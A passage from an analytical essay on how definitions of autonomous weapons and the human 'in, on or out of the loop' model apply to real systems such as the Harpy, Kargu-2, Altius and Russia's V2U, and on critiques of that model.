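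No weapon of the time came close to meeting the British definition. Enemark told the Lords committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that it seemed to cover only systems controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI. The campaign organisation Article 36 warned in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that Britain could use the definition to promise not to develop autonomous weapons without limiting the autonomy of the weapons it did develop. Taddeo and Blanchard agreed, and thought in 2022 that AI was very unlikely ever to gain the capabilities the definition required. That prediction looks less certain now that AI systems can act on quite general instructions. A ban using the old British definition might have begun to cover real weapons, or lawyers might have argued indefinitely about whether the software "understood" its orders. This uncertainty illustrates why the CCW group was wary of technical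 thresholds.

China's 2018 position paper lists five characteristics, and a weapon must have all of them before prohibition applies, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. The weapon must be lethal. It must act without human intervention or control throughout its task, and there must be no way to terminate it once it has started. It must have an indiscriminate effect, killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It must also evolve by learning from its environment, so that its capabilities expand beyond human expectations. The lack of human control and the impossibility of termination together amount to a human out of the loop, so the definition tests human control as well as capability. But the laws of war already forbid inherently indiscriminate weapons, so a ban that requires all five characteristics would add very little.

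The Israeli Harpy shows how much a weapon's classification depends on the wording of the definition. Its operator launches it towards a wide area without knowing which target it will hit. It flies a search pattern, looks for enemy radars that match its criteria, and dives into one it finds. Scharre and Horowitz class it as out of the loop, though they note that the sensor on such a weapon may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The table applies six of the definitions in Taddeo and Blanchard's comparison, and the later British position, as if each set the scope of a ban.

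| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Would a ban cover the Harpy? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | It can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| ICRC, 2016 | It can select and attack targets without human intervention | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2017 | It selects and engages targets that match set criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Yes |
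| France, 2016 | It has no link at all to the chain of command and most likely learns | No; France said that no such weapon existed |
| United Kingdom, 2016 and 2018 | It understands higher-level intent | No |
| China, 2018 | It has all five characteristics | No; it attacks only certain radars and doesn't evolve |
| United Kingdom, since 2022 | It operates without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Unclear |

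The definitions that would cover the Harpy also differ from one another. A ban using the American wording would include weapons with a human on the loop, and Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such weapons. The Dutch wording leaves out weapons whose operators can stop an attack after launch.

### What has changed since

Britain abandoned the test of machine understanding in 2022. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published that year, the Ministry of Defence instead opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The British campaign group Article 36 recognised this as significant in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, but complained that it lacked detail. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, Britain used the same test to explain what "fully autonomous" means, though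 it had refused to adopt a formal definition earlier that year.

So Britain's policy has shifted its focus from the machine's complexity to the human's role, but it has not adopted the loop model. Under the 2022 policy, people can be involved by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand. The ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a human could react. For the Harpy, the question would be whether choosing the search area and the type of radar to attack is enough involvement. The policy leaves this to be decided case by case.

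TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026, and that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, later suggested that exceptional circumstances might require taking the human out of the decision. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that officials were considering lifting requirements for humans always to choose targets. Britain's 2022 policy contains no such blanket requirement, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. Another minister, Luke Pollard, has told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must still have human involvement. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Britain has joined the consensus on preparing a UN instrument, whose legal form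 is undecided.

China kept its five-part threshold through the CCW group's 2025 sessions. For weapons that do not meet it, China calls for "appropriate" human involvement, which is closer to on-the-loop supervision than to human approval of every target, according to the Lieber Institute article.

### Differences that the loop position leaves out

Two weapons with the same loop position can carry very different risks. One may attack only radars, while the other attacks people, who are hard to sort into combatants and civilians. The risk also depends on the surroundings. Scharre and Horowitz note that there are fewer civilians to hit under the sea, and the UK Government response suggests that an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a complex urban environment. A fixed gun on a border also carries different risks from a machine that patrols a wide area.

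A longer search adds to the risk because the situation has more time to change after the last human decision. But a weapon that searches for ten minutes and one that searches for ten hours are both out of the loop if nobody can intervene. A 2016 Holy See paper for the CCW, which SIPRI cites, tried to account for such differences. Its criteria included the degree and duration of supervision, the predictability of the robot's behaviour and the environment in which it operates. Limits on targets, area and time can be a form of human control, but they don't change a weapon's loop position unless they amount to selecting particular targets.

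The loop position also doesn't depend on reliability. Imagine two guns that fire by themselves while an operator watches, so that both have a human on the loop. One misidentifies a target once in 100,000 engagements, and the other once in 100. Over 1,000 engagements without operator intervention, we would expect 0.01 mistakes from the first gun and 10 from the second. Testing can reveal some of this difference, but an enemy may look for errors that the tests missed. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion so slightly that a human would see no change, but the software labelled it a library.

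## Classifying real weapons

The design of a weapon rarely settles its loop position. Many weapons have several modes, and an army can forbid its crews to use some of them. An analyst can classify a real weapon in four steps:

1. Name the mode in use. A gun with a manual and an automatic setting needs a separate classification for each. If the maker has redesigned the weapon, the version matters too.
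2. Find out who selects the target. If a person chose or approved this particular target or target group, the human is in the loop.
3. If no person selected the target, find out whether anyone can halt the attack in time. If someone can, the human is on the loop. Otherwise the human is out of the loop.
4. Record what the machine could do in its other modes, and what its users' rules permit.

The fourth step shows how easily the classification could change, though it doesn't affect the classification itself. An army can quickly lift a ban on an automatic mode, but if the weapon has no such mode, the army would have to build one.

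### Ten weapons

A remotely piloted drone is the simplest case, because its crew watches video from the aircraft, picks each target and fires.

The Switchblade 600, made by the US company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. According to Tan's article in Just Security, earlier versions could pursue a selected target even after losing their data link, but an operator flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. The human is in the loop because, as with a homing missile, someone chose the target before the machine took over.

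Air defence weapons are harder to classify because their crews can switch them between modes. In manual mode, the Phalanx gun recommends firing and a sailor has to press the button. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless a sailor orders it to hold fire. The Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator has to approve each launch, and an automatic mode in which it launches unless an operator intervenes.

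Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* described an operator who receives a recommended response and must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. By that description, the human is in the loop.

South Korea developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun to guard its border with North Korea. The gun uses infrared and ordinary cameras to detect people and a laser to measure their distance, and it can demand a spoken access code. Someone who doesn't give the code may face an alarm, rubber bullets or a machine gun. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University found that either a soldier or the robot itself could fire the weapon. The maker, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the robot could not fire automatically at people or objects it detected.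 If the study was right, the gun has a mode in which it fires on its own but an operator can override it, which puts the human on the loop. The project is highly classified, so outsiders have had little chance to check whether this mode exists.

The Harpy is far more sophisticated than a landmine, but both leave the human out of the loop. A Harpy can stay over its target area for up to nine hours, according to an article by the journalist James Vincent, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook. The Harpy needs that time because crews often switch off their radars to hide from such weapons.

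| Weapon and mode | Who selects the target? | Can anyone halt the attack? | Human's position | Other modes and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The crew | Yes, at least until it fires | In | The crew's rules may require a superior's approval |
| Homing missile that locks on after launch | The crew, by aim and timing | Often not | In | It can hit whatever is in its basket, so the crew's procedures matter |
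| Phalanx, automatic | The gun | Yes, with seconds to spare at most | On | In manual mode the human is in the loop |
| Patriot, automatic | The system | Yes, but quickly | On | In semi-automatic mode the human is in the loop |
| Iron Dome, as Human Rights Watch described it | The operator, on the computer's recommendation | Yes, by withholding the command | In | The computer does everything up to the command |
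| SGR-A1 | A soldier, according to the maker | Yes | In | The 2008 study reported an automatic mode, which would put the human on the loop |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Nobody | No | Out | States in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty may not use it |
| Harpy | The Harpy | No | Out | It attacks only radars, and its users can choose the search area |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | The operator | Yes, while the link works | In | It can finish the attack after losing the link |
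| Altius, as its maker says crews use it | The operator | Yes, by refusing to approve | In | It can reportedly carry out the whole mission alone |

### Why Phalanx and Iron Dome change position

Other sources classify some of these weapons differently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, classifies Phalanx, Iron Dome and sentry guns as human-out-of-the-loop weapons. It says that each may allow human control, but that a human monitors and reacts far too slowly compared with the machine.

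The disagreement about the Phalanx is over the words "in time", since everyone agrees that a sailor can order the gun to hold fire. If a missile is a few seconds away, the entry is probably right that the order would come too late to correct a mistake. But if the crew sees a friendly helicopter a minute before the gun would shoot, they have time to stop it. Any classification that doesn't specify the situation depends on an assumption about warning time, and the one in the table is based on the crew having at least some warning.

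Iron Dome's classification depends on how "select" and "engage" are defined. In the encyclopedia entry, the system selects an object when its radar detects and identifies it, and engages it by deciding whether it is a viable target. By those definitions, Iron Dome has selected and engaged a rocket before an operator does anything. Under Directive 3000.09, identification comes before selection, and engagement involves attacking the object, so an operator who must still give the command to fire makes the decision that matters for classification.

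According to the entry, a sentry gun is also out of the loop even if a commander can turn it off, because once activated it selects and engages targets by itself. But on-the-loop weapons do that too, so a more useful test is whether somebody is watching the gun and can switch it off during an attack. A gun with an attentive guard beside its off switch might pass that test.

The word "semi-autonomous" is also a source of confusion. The entry applies it to on-the-loop weapons, whereas the directive reserves it for weapons that engage only what an operator has selected. For example, the entry places a self-aiming rifle on the loop. The rifle decides when to shoot, but only after a human has selected the target, so it is a good example of a semi-autonomous weapon in the directive's sense, with a human in the loop. The difference could matter a great deal if a government publicly promised to use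 only semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive's definition, it would be promising human approval of targets, but under the entry's, perhaps only a human veto.

### Altius: one drone in three positions

The Altius is a drone made by the US defence company Anduril. Its larger armed version, the Altius-700M, can fly for 75 minutes and up to 160 kilometres, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. With Anduril's Lattice software, the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. One operator can control several at once and give each a different mission, according to The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target*.

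Defence ReDefined's *Anduril Industries announces the development of AI loitering munitions* interpreted Anduril as claiming that the drone needs no human intervention, which suggests a human out of the loop. Anduril has also marketed the drone with an "operator on the loop", who supervises the mission and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview that Tan cites in Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that when the drone has found a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop.

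All three accounts could be true. The first describes what the software can do without help, the second a supervisory role the system supports, and the third how crews were using it. Tan lists the Altius among weapons that could be autonomous but that crews reportedly run as semi-autonomous.

The evidence for this restraint is thin, however, because it is a 2023 description by the chief executive of the company that sells the drone. In March 2025 Britain announced that it would supply Ukraine with nearly £30 million worth of Altius munitions, according to European Security & Defence's *Anduril LMs to Ukraine* (2025). The earlier description can't establish how Ukrainian crews use them. Those crews face heavy jamming, which might cut the link before an operator could approve an attack. The drone would then have to abandon the attack or go ahead without approval, and its loop position would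 depend on which its users had chosen. The table's entry for Altius is best read as a report of one operating procedure at one time.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter that attacks by exploding close to its target. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that it can select human targets using machine learning, but that an operator can also control it manually. Its classification in any attack therefore depends on which mode the operator used.

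In 2020 the Libyan government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported to the UN Security Council (2021) that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The panel added that users had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without needing a data connection to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

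The panel's words support a weaker claim than the one news outlets took from them, that robots might have hunted people by themselves for the first time. Because of the "or", readers can't tell which weapon carried out which attack. A drone that doesn't need a data link may still have had one throughout. A homing missile can also attack without a link after its crew has chosen the target. The word "find" suggests that the drone searched for targets, but a missile that locks on after launch also searches for its target.

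The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Vincent applies the phrase "suffered significant casualties" to Haftar's forces, but the panel applied it to those forces' Pantsir air defence systems. The panel based this part of its report on confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, published analyses and social media commentary, and did not present evidence from a particular flight.

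Analysts drew different conclusions. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treated a Kargu-2 strike on a retreating column as fact. Zak Kallenborn, a drone researcher, told Vincent that the report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies, agreed that crews could use the drone autonomously but didn't think anyone knew whether they had. He added that the fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to one weapon. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn also said that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, so he and McDonald disagreed mainly about how much to read into the panel's wording.

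STM, which makes the Kargu, denied the panel's account. Its product page, *KARGU*, states that the operator performs the whole strike under the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said that an operator presses a button and can cancel at any time before the attack. Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the panel's account, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for issuing the final order.

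These denials mostly concern how the drone is allowed to be used. A Turkish procedure doesn't show what a Libyan crew did, if a Libyan crew was operating the drone. STM had advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to vehicles and people, so its man-in-the-loop principle may be a rule for operators rather than a limit of the software. The Kargu-2 is best classified as probably able to attack with a human out of the loop, although its maker says a human must be in the loop. The mode used in Libya is unknown, and witnesses couldn't have identified it because, as Kallenborn pointed out, the drone looks the same in either mode.

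Nasu thought that the argument over whether a robot had killed someone was misguided. He was more concerned with whether the drone could recognise fighters who were wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. This matters especially in an attack on retreating troops. A human in the loop might help, but knowing whether a human was in, on or out of the loop wouldn't be enough to answer his question.

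A Harpy may have been a clearer case in the same war. The panel also listed one among the weapons that reached the government's side, with a date in April 2020. It credited "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with helping to defeat the Pantsirs, which use radar, the Harpy's usual target. If anyone launched that Harpy, it very likely attacked with a human out of the loop, though it couldn't have found the Pantsirs that had their radars off. The Harpy attracted much less attention, perhaps because it targets radars rather than people.

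### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, drones commonly complete attacks without their operators because of jamming. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual arrangement, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a target, and software guides the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides to use the technology.

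Even simple software can follow a target. The operator of a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, locks on to a target, and the drone then follows whatever moving object stands out from the background. It doesn't classify the object as a tank or anything else, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. A human is in the loop because the operator chose the target, but a drone this simple might follow the wrong vehicle if two crossed paths.

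Some writers describe this kind of guidance as a move out of the loop. CSIS thought that reported upgrades to Russia's Lancet loitering munition pointed to a shift from an operator in the loop to "supervised autonomy", because AI plays a decisive role once the attack has begun. Ukrainian specialists doubted this after watching footage of one strike, because the final manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's. They disagreed about whether a human or AI steered the Lancet, but under the loop model a human is in the loop either way, provided that the operator had already selected the target.

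In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Tan writes in Just Security that operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could adjust its path after losing its signal, identify and prioritise targets with computer vision, and explode on impact.

This seems to fit the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Aircraft parked on a particular airfield are a discrete group, and unlike Tan's tanks they are unlikely to scatter in the last few seconds. If a drone lost its signal and chose which bomber in the group to attack, the human would still be in the loop. But this classification requires the operators to have selected a group. If a drone could have attacked any aircraft it recognised anywhere on the base, classifying it as semi-autonomous would require showing that the operator meant to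 select them all and knew roughly what was there.

### The V2U loses its modem

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details of it in June 2025 and said it could use AI to search for and select targets. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), its first known use in combat was in February 2025. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robotics, and can apparently navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images.

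Yet the V2U also had a mobile-data connection, using a Ukrainian provider's SIM card, that let an operator fly it by video. An operator of the early V2U might have flown it to a target (in the loop), watched it attack by itself with the ability to take over (on the loop), or left it alone (out of the loop). The directorate's description of its AI isn't enough to tell which applied to a given flight.

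CSIS found that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Nobody could approve or stop an attack by the later drones after launch, which rules out a human on the loop. A human could still be in the loop, because a crew can choose a target before launch, as it does when it sends a cruise missile to the coordinates of a bridge. Showing that the human is out of the loop also requires evidence that the drone searches for its own targets.

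The best-known evidence of that comes from May 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who examines recovered drones, reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. They formed a circle, using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. CSIS reports that the drones had left a preplanned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians, which would mean they selected the targets themselves. But V2Us still carried modems at the time, so an operator might have redirected them, and the evidence that nobody could contact the drones comes from a different month.

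Long War Journal suggested that the AI in an autonomous attack on civilians may have failed to tell civilian from military targets, or that its developers may have programmed it to target civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, such a drone would probably recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers quite easily, but struggle to identify soldiers' civilian cars unless it saw people in uniform get in. If the drones chose the targets, the human would be out of the loop under either explanation, although only the first would involve a mistake by the machine.

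In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. CSIS later concluded that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous drone. The conclusions probably differ largely because the modems had since disappeared. The two also used different standards, since the Institute was partly asking whether drones could reason and adapt to the battlefield, which the loop model doesn't require.

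### Systems fielded or shown in 2026

Reports about newer systems often leave out who selects the target. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, which could plan their own flight paths when jammed. Such autonomous navigation is possible whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. In September the US Air Force described its first uncrewed wingmen, meant to fly with crewed fighters, as semi-autonomous.

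Army Recognition's *STM executes Türkiye’s first live-fire drone swarm using 20 KARGU loitering munitions* reported that STM had demonstrated a swarm of 20 Kargu drones in a live-fire test. The drones flew to the area by themselves and split into groups for three separate targets. STM says they then attacked simultaneously on a single command from one operator. If the operator chose the three targets, the human was in the loop, even though one command released the whole swarm. If the software chose them and the operator pressed "attack" without knowing what they were, that command would not count as approval of the targets.

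On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded against an apartment building near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called the drone fully autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times, which investigated the attack, that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In June 2026, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that ten drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has confirmed this.

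The physical evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better than the evidence from Libya. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in two of them and could read the unencrypted data, which included terrain images and code specifying the targets the software was trained to attack. The drone that hit the building was most likely targeting propane tanks and missed.

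Even so, two accounts of the New York Times investigation leave it unclear whether the operators or the drone selected the target. Hindustan Times reports that operators launched the drones towards a petrol station but sent them to an area without designating a target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, and that it selected a target itself only in the final stretch.

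If the operators meant to destroy that station and the software only had to find the tanks there, the attack resembled one with a homing missile that locks on after launch. A defender of the drone could argue that a human was in the loop. If the drone was allowed to attack any propane tank it detected along the way, the human was out of the loop. The classification therefore depends on where the software began to search and how large an area it covered. It can't be inferred from the deaths, because a missile can also miss the target its crew chose and hit a building.

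Hindustan Times points out that a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that chooses its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. Inspectors may therefore have to classify such drones from wreckage. At Zaporizhzhia, they got as far as they did only because the Russians had not encrypted the computer.

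## Where the boundary of the loop is drawn

Better evidence about the Zaporizhzhia drone would probably settle whether a human was in or out of the loop. Critics of the loop model argue that, even with complete evidence, one system can have a human in, on or out of the loop, depending on which decisions someone counts as part of the loop.

Officials use the word "loop" for different decisions. Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind of the US Air Force told Defense One (2024) that drone swarms would need a human "on the loop, not in the loop". He was talking about flying. The operator would monitor a drone's mission instead of steering it, and could still approve every shot. Readers who know the phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons would take it to mean that the drones will attack without approval.

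### From cruise control to the wingman

DiNapoli uses adaptive cruise control to illustrate the problem. Mitsubishi's 1992 version only warned the driver of objects ahead, but many newer systems slow the car by themselves. The driver of such a car can be classified as in or on the loop, depending on what the loop includes. If it is the whole business of driving, including steering and deciding when to switch the system on, the driver is in the loop. If it is only the control of speed and distance, the car does this itself and the driver is on the loop.

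The same problem arises with the US Air Force's uncrewed wingman, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the pilot of the crewed aircraft would be "essentially calling plays", like a coach in American football. DiNapoli asks whether that puts the pilot in the loop. Few people would say that a coach who calls a play from the sideline is in the play, which suggests that the pilot is on the loop. But Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The wingman might also leave its mission briefly to deal with a threat to the pilot, and it is unclear whether the original order would cover that.

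A definition of the loop can also be so broad that it covers every weapon. DiNapoli quotes James Baker's argument in *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop with AI, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. By that standard, even a landmine has a human in the loop, because people designed and laid it.

### Chapa's missile and swarm

Joseph Chapa, a Defense Department official, made the objection in general terms in *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"* (2024). According to DiNapoli, Chapa argues that a human's place depends entirely on how one draws the loop.

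An article in the magazine Providence makes the same argument with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot selects a hostile aircraft, and the missile locks on after launch and calculates its own intercept course. The human is out of the loop if the loop covers only the choice of intercept course, but in it if the loop includes the decision to release the missile at that aircraft.

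A British training card, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, repeats the AMRAAM example and adds three more positions. A human "over" the loop has strategic oversight but less ability to intervene, one "beside" it works in partnership with the machine, and one "after" it reviews what happened. The card warns that the meaning of these labels still depends on how broadly someone defines the loop. It defines "in the loop" more strictly than most, requiring human input at every stage, so a pilot who can do nothing after releasing an AMRAAM might not qualify.

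Chapa also applied the "mother of all briefings", General Norman Schwarzkopf's account of the 1991 campaign against Iraq, to an imagined swarm of autonomous drones, and argued that the swarm could fit all three labels. Suppose, for example, that a general approves a plan to send a swarm to destroy forty particular tanks on a ridge. Officers watch on a screen and can recall the swarm, but each drone picks one of the forty tanks and dives at it too fast for anyone to react. Humans are in the loop if we consider the general's decision, on the loop if we consider the swarm's mission, and out of the loop if we consider only one drone's choice of tank and final dive.

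### DiNapoli's four objections

DiNapoli gives four reasons why the Department of Defense should stop using the model, one of which is that the loop is hard to delimit. Three law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, tried to solve this problem by defining a human in the loop as someone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. They acknowledge that this definition also includes people whom others would describe as on the loop. DiNapoli expects the problem to grow as AI becomes more general. If a car with cruise control can also steer and park, for example, it is harder to say which system an investigator should examine after a crash.

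The model also sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human might have in an automated decision, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" whose job somebody wants to preserve. DiNapoli points out that the warm body is as much in the loop as the person who corrects errors. The operator of the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, has very little time to certify the target. A former operator of such a gun described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the projectile.

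DiNapoli overstates this objection by writing that it doesn't matter whether the human is awake or asleep at the switch, which is true only of weapons that can fire without approval. The more serious worry is that an operator who is awake will approve whatever the machine recommends. How often that happens has to be learned from experiments and accident reports.

DiNapoli also objects that the model focuses attention on the machine's operators rather than on the people who designed and tested it. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed to another station on the bridge, and the crew had not understood what had happened. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering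 system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to the news organisation ProPublica, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology has faced any known consequences.

The accident is good evidence that investigators can blame an operator for a designer's mistake. It is weaker evidence against the loop model, which sorts weapons by who controls an attack and doesn't imply that this person is solely to blame. A military can classify a gun by its operator's role and still hold the manufacturer responsible for a confusing screen. But officials who stop inquiring once they know a human is in the loop may never examine the screen.

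DiNapoli's most fundamental objection is that the model starts with a machine and then finds a place for the human, although war is a human activity and machines are only tools. Writing in Providence, DiNapoli proposes defining the human's task first and then asking where a machine could help. DiNapoli also prefers to speak of hybrid systems, in which many people and programs share the work.

This is partly a matter of emphasis, because a weapon gets the same label whichever end the analyst starts from. The political scientist Bode (2025) gives the objection more practical force in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, arguing that when people work with AI, the ability to decide and act becomes distributed between them because it comes from their interaction. A commander may choose a target, but from options that software has found and using information it has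 displayed. Saying that the human chose the target is then true, but it omits the software's part in the choice.

### Fixing the loop to one target

Defenders of the model can reply that its boundary is already fixed. The 2012 definitions concern only the decision to select and engage a target, not steering or intercept courses. Tan, writing in Just Security, likewise finds that the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who judges the target. If everyone uses "loop" for that decision alone, most of the puzzling cases have an answer.

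| What happens | Did a human select the target? | Human's position |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot releases an AMRAAM at an aircraft identified as hostile | Yes | In |
| A pilot tells the wingman to shoot down one particular bomber | Yes | In |
| A commander sends the wingman to shoot down any enemy bomber it finds | No, only a type of target | On if someone can stop each attack in time, otherwise out |
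| The wingman leaves its mission to attack a fighter that threatens the pilot | No | On if the pilot can stop it in time, otherwise out |
| A general sends a swarm against forty particular tanks | Yes, as a group | In |
| A general sends a swarm against any tank in the province | No, only a type of target | On if someone can stop each attack in time, otherwise out |

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), an article by a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09, describes two generations of uncrewed wingmen. In the first, a human pilot oversees the use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander authorises to target any enemy bomber, and that launches missiles once it has identified one.

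"Calling plays" therefore has no single classification, because it depends on whether the play names a target. A wingman's classification can change several times in one flight. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* describes similar mixtures, such as a missile defence system that carries out an intercept automatically once an operator authorises it. With the boundary of the loop fixed, that operator is in the loop if they authorised the intercept of a particular missile.

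The reply rebuts the claim that classification is arbitrary, but it doesn't do much to clarify how people talk about the loop. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North American airspace, told a Senate committee that in some US systems "the human is the loop". When an official promises to keep a human in the loop without saying which decision the human will make, the public can't tell what the promise covers.

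Fixing the boundary also has drawbacks. It excludes the work of the engineers who decided what the software would recognise as a tank, and of the commanders who decided where to send the weapon. An officer who studied six tanks for an hour gets the same label as one who approved them at a glance. A fixed boundary also does not settle Tan's case of the scattered formation.

### Wider loops

Some writers place the excluded decisions in a second loop. In 2015 two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs and one on international law, published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. They accepted that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without a human, but argued that people remain in a "wider loop" because they decide what characteristics a target must have and whether to deploy the weapon, having considered where it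 will operate and whom it might harm.

For example, no human is in the Harpy's narrow loop, but the people who choose its search area and launch it are in the wider one.

A related distinction is between the firing loop, where a person decides whether a particular weapon attacks a particular target, and the policy loop, where people set the rules for when and against what the weapon may be used. A government might ban attacks on people but allow attacks on missiles. The officials who set that rule would be in the policy loop for every shot a Phalanx fires in automatic mode.

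Horowitz distinguishes between tactical and operational loops. Before a Phalanx gun fires in automatic mode, a commander has authorised its use to protect the ship, and an operator has switched the mode on. Both have exercised judgment, though neither chose the missile that the gun shoots down. In Horowitz's view, much of the confusion comes from conflating the two loops. An official who says that a human is always in the loop may mean that someone always authorises the mission, while the audience thinks that someone approves every shot. Horowitz would drop the phrase and say instead that a human is always responsible for the use of force.

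Naming the loops makes such promises easier to check. But practically every weapon has a human in the wider loop, because someone in the military decides to deploy it, so a ban on weapons without one would ban almost nothing. A useful rule would need to set a minimum for what the people in that loop must decide, such as how large an area the weapon may search and for how long. Without that minimum, a government could move from approving each target to approving a whole campaign and truthfully say that it had kept a human in the loop.

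### Software that draws up the target list

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but doesn't fire. Bode distinguishes three kinds of use: descriptive, such as combining data from many sensors; predictive, such as estimating what an enemy will do; and prescriptive, such as recommending a course of action. Under the loop model, all three have a human in the loop because a person still decides whether to attack.

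Israel's Habsora, or "the Gospel", is the best-known example. The Israeli military describes it as a system that rapidly extracts intelligence and produces a recommendation for a human analyst, and says the aim is for the recommendation to fully match the analyst's own identification. DiNapoli cites press reports that Israel often ran out of good targets in earlier conflicts, and that the new system helped it assemble targets faster than it could attack them.

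Suppose software examines 10,000 buildings and lists 100 as military targets, and an officer rejects 10 and approves 90. The officer decided on every strike, but the software selected the 100 buildings and probably supplied much of the evidence about them. If it misidentified a family home as a headquarters, the officer has to notice the error in material that presents the home as a headquarters. The loop model classifies this officer as "in the loop", the same label it gives an officer who found all 90 targets by reading intelligence reports for a month.

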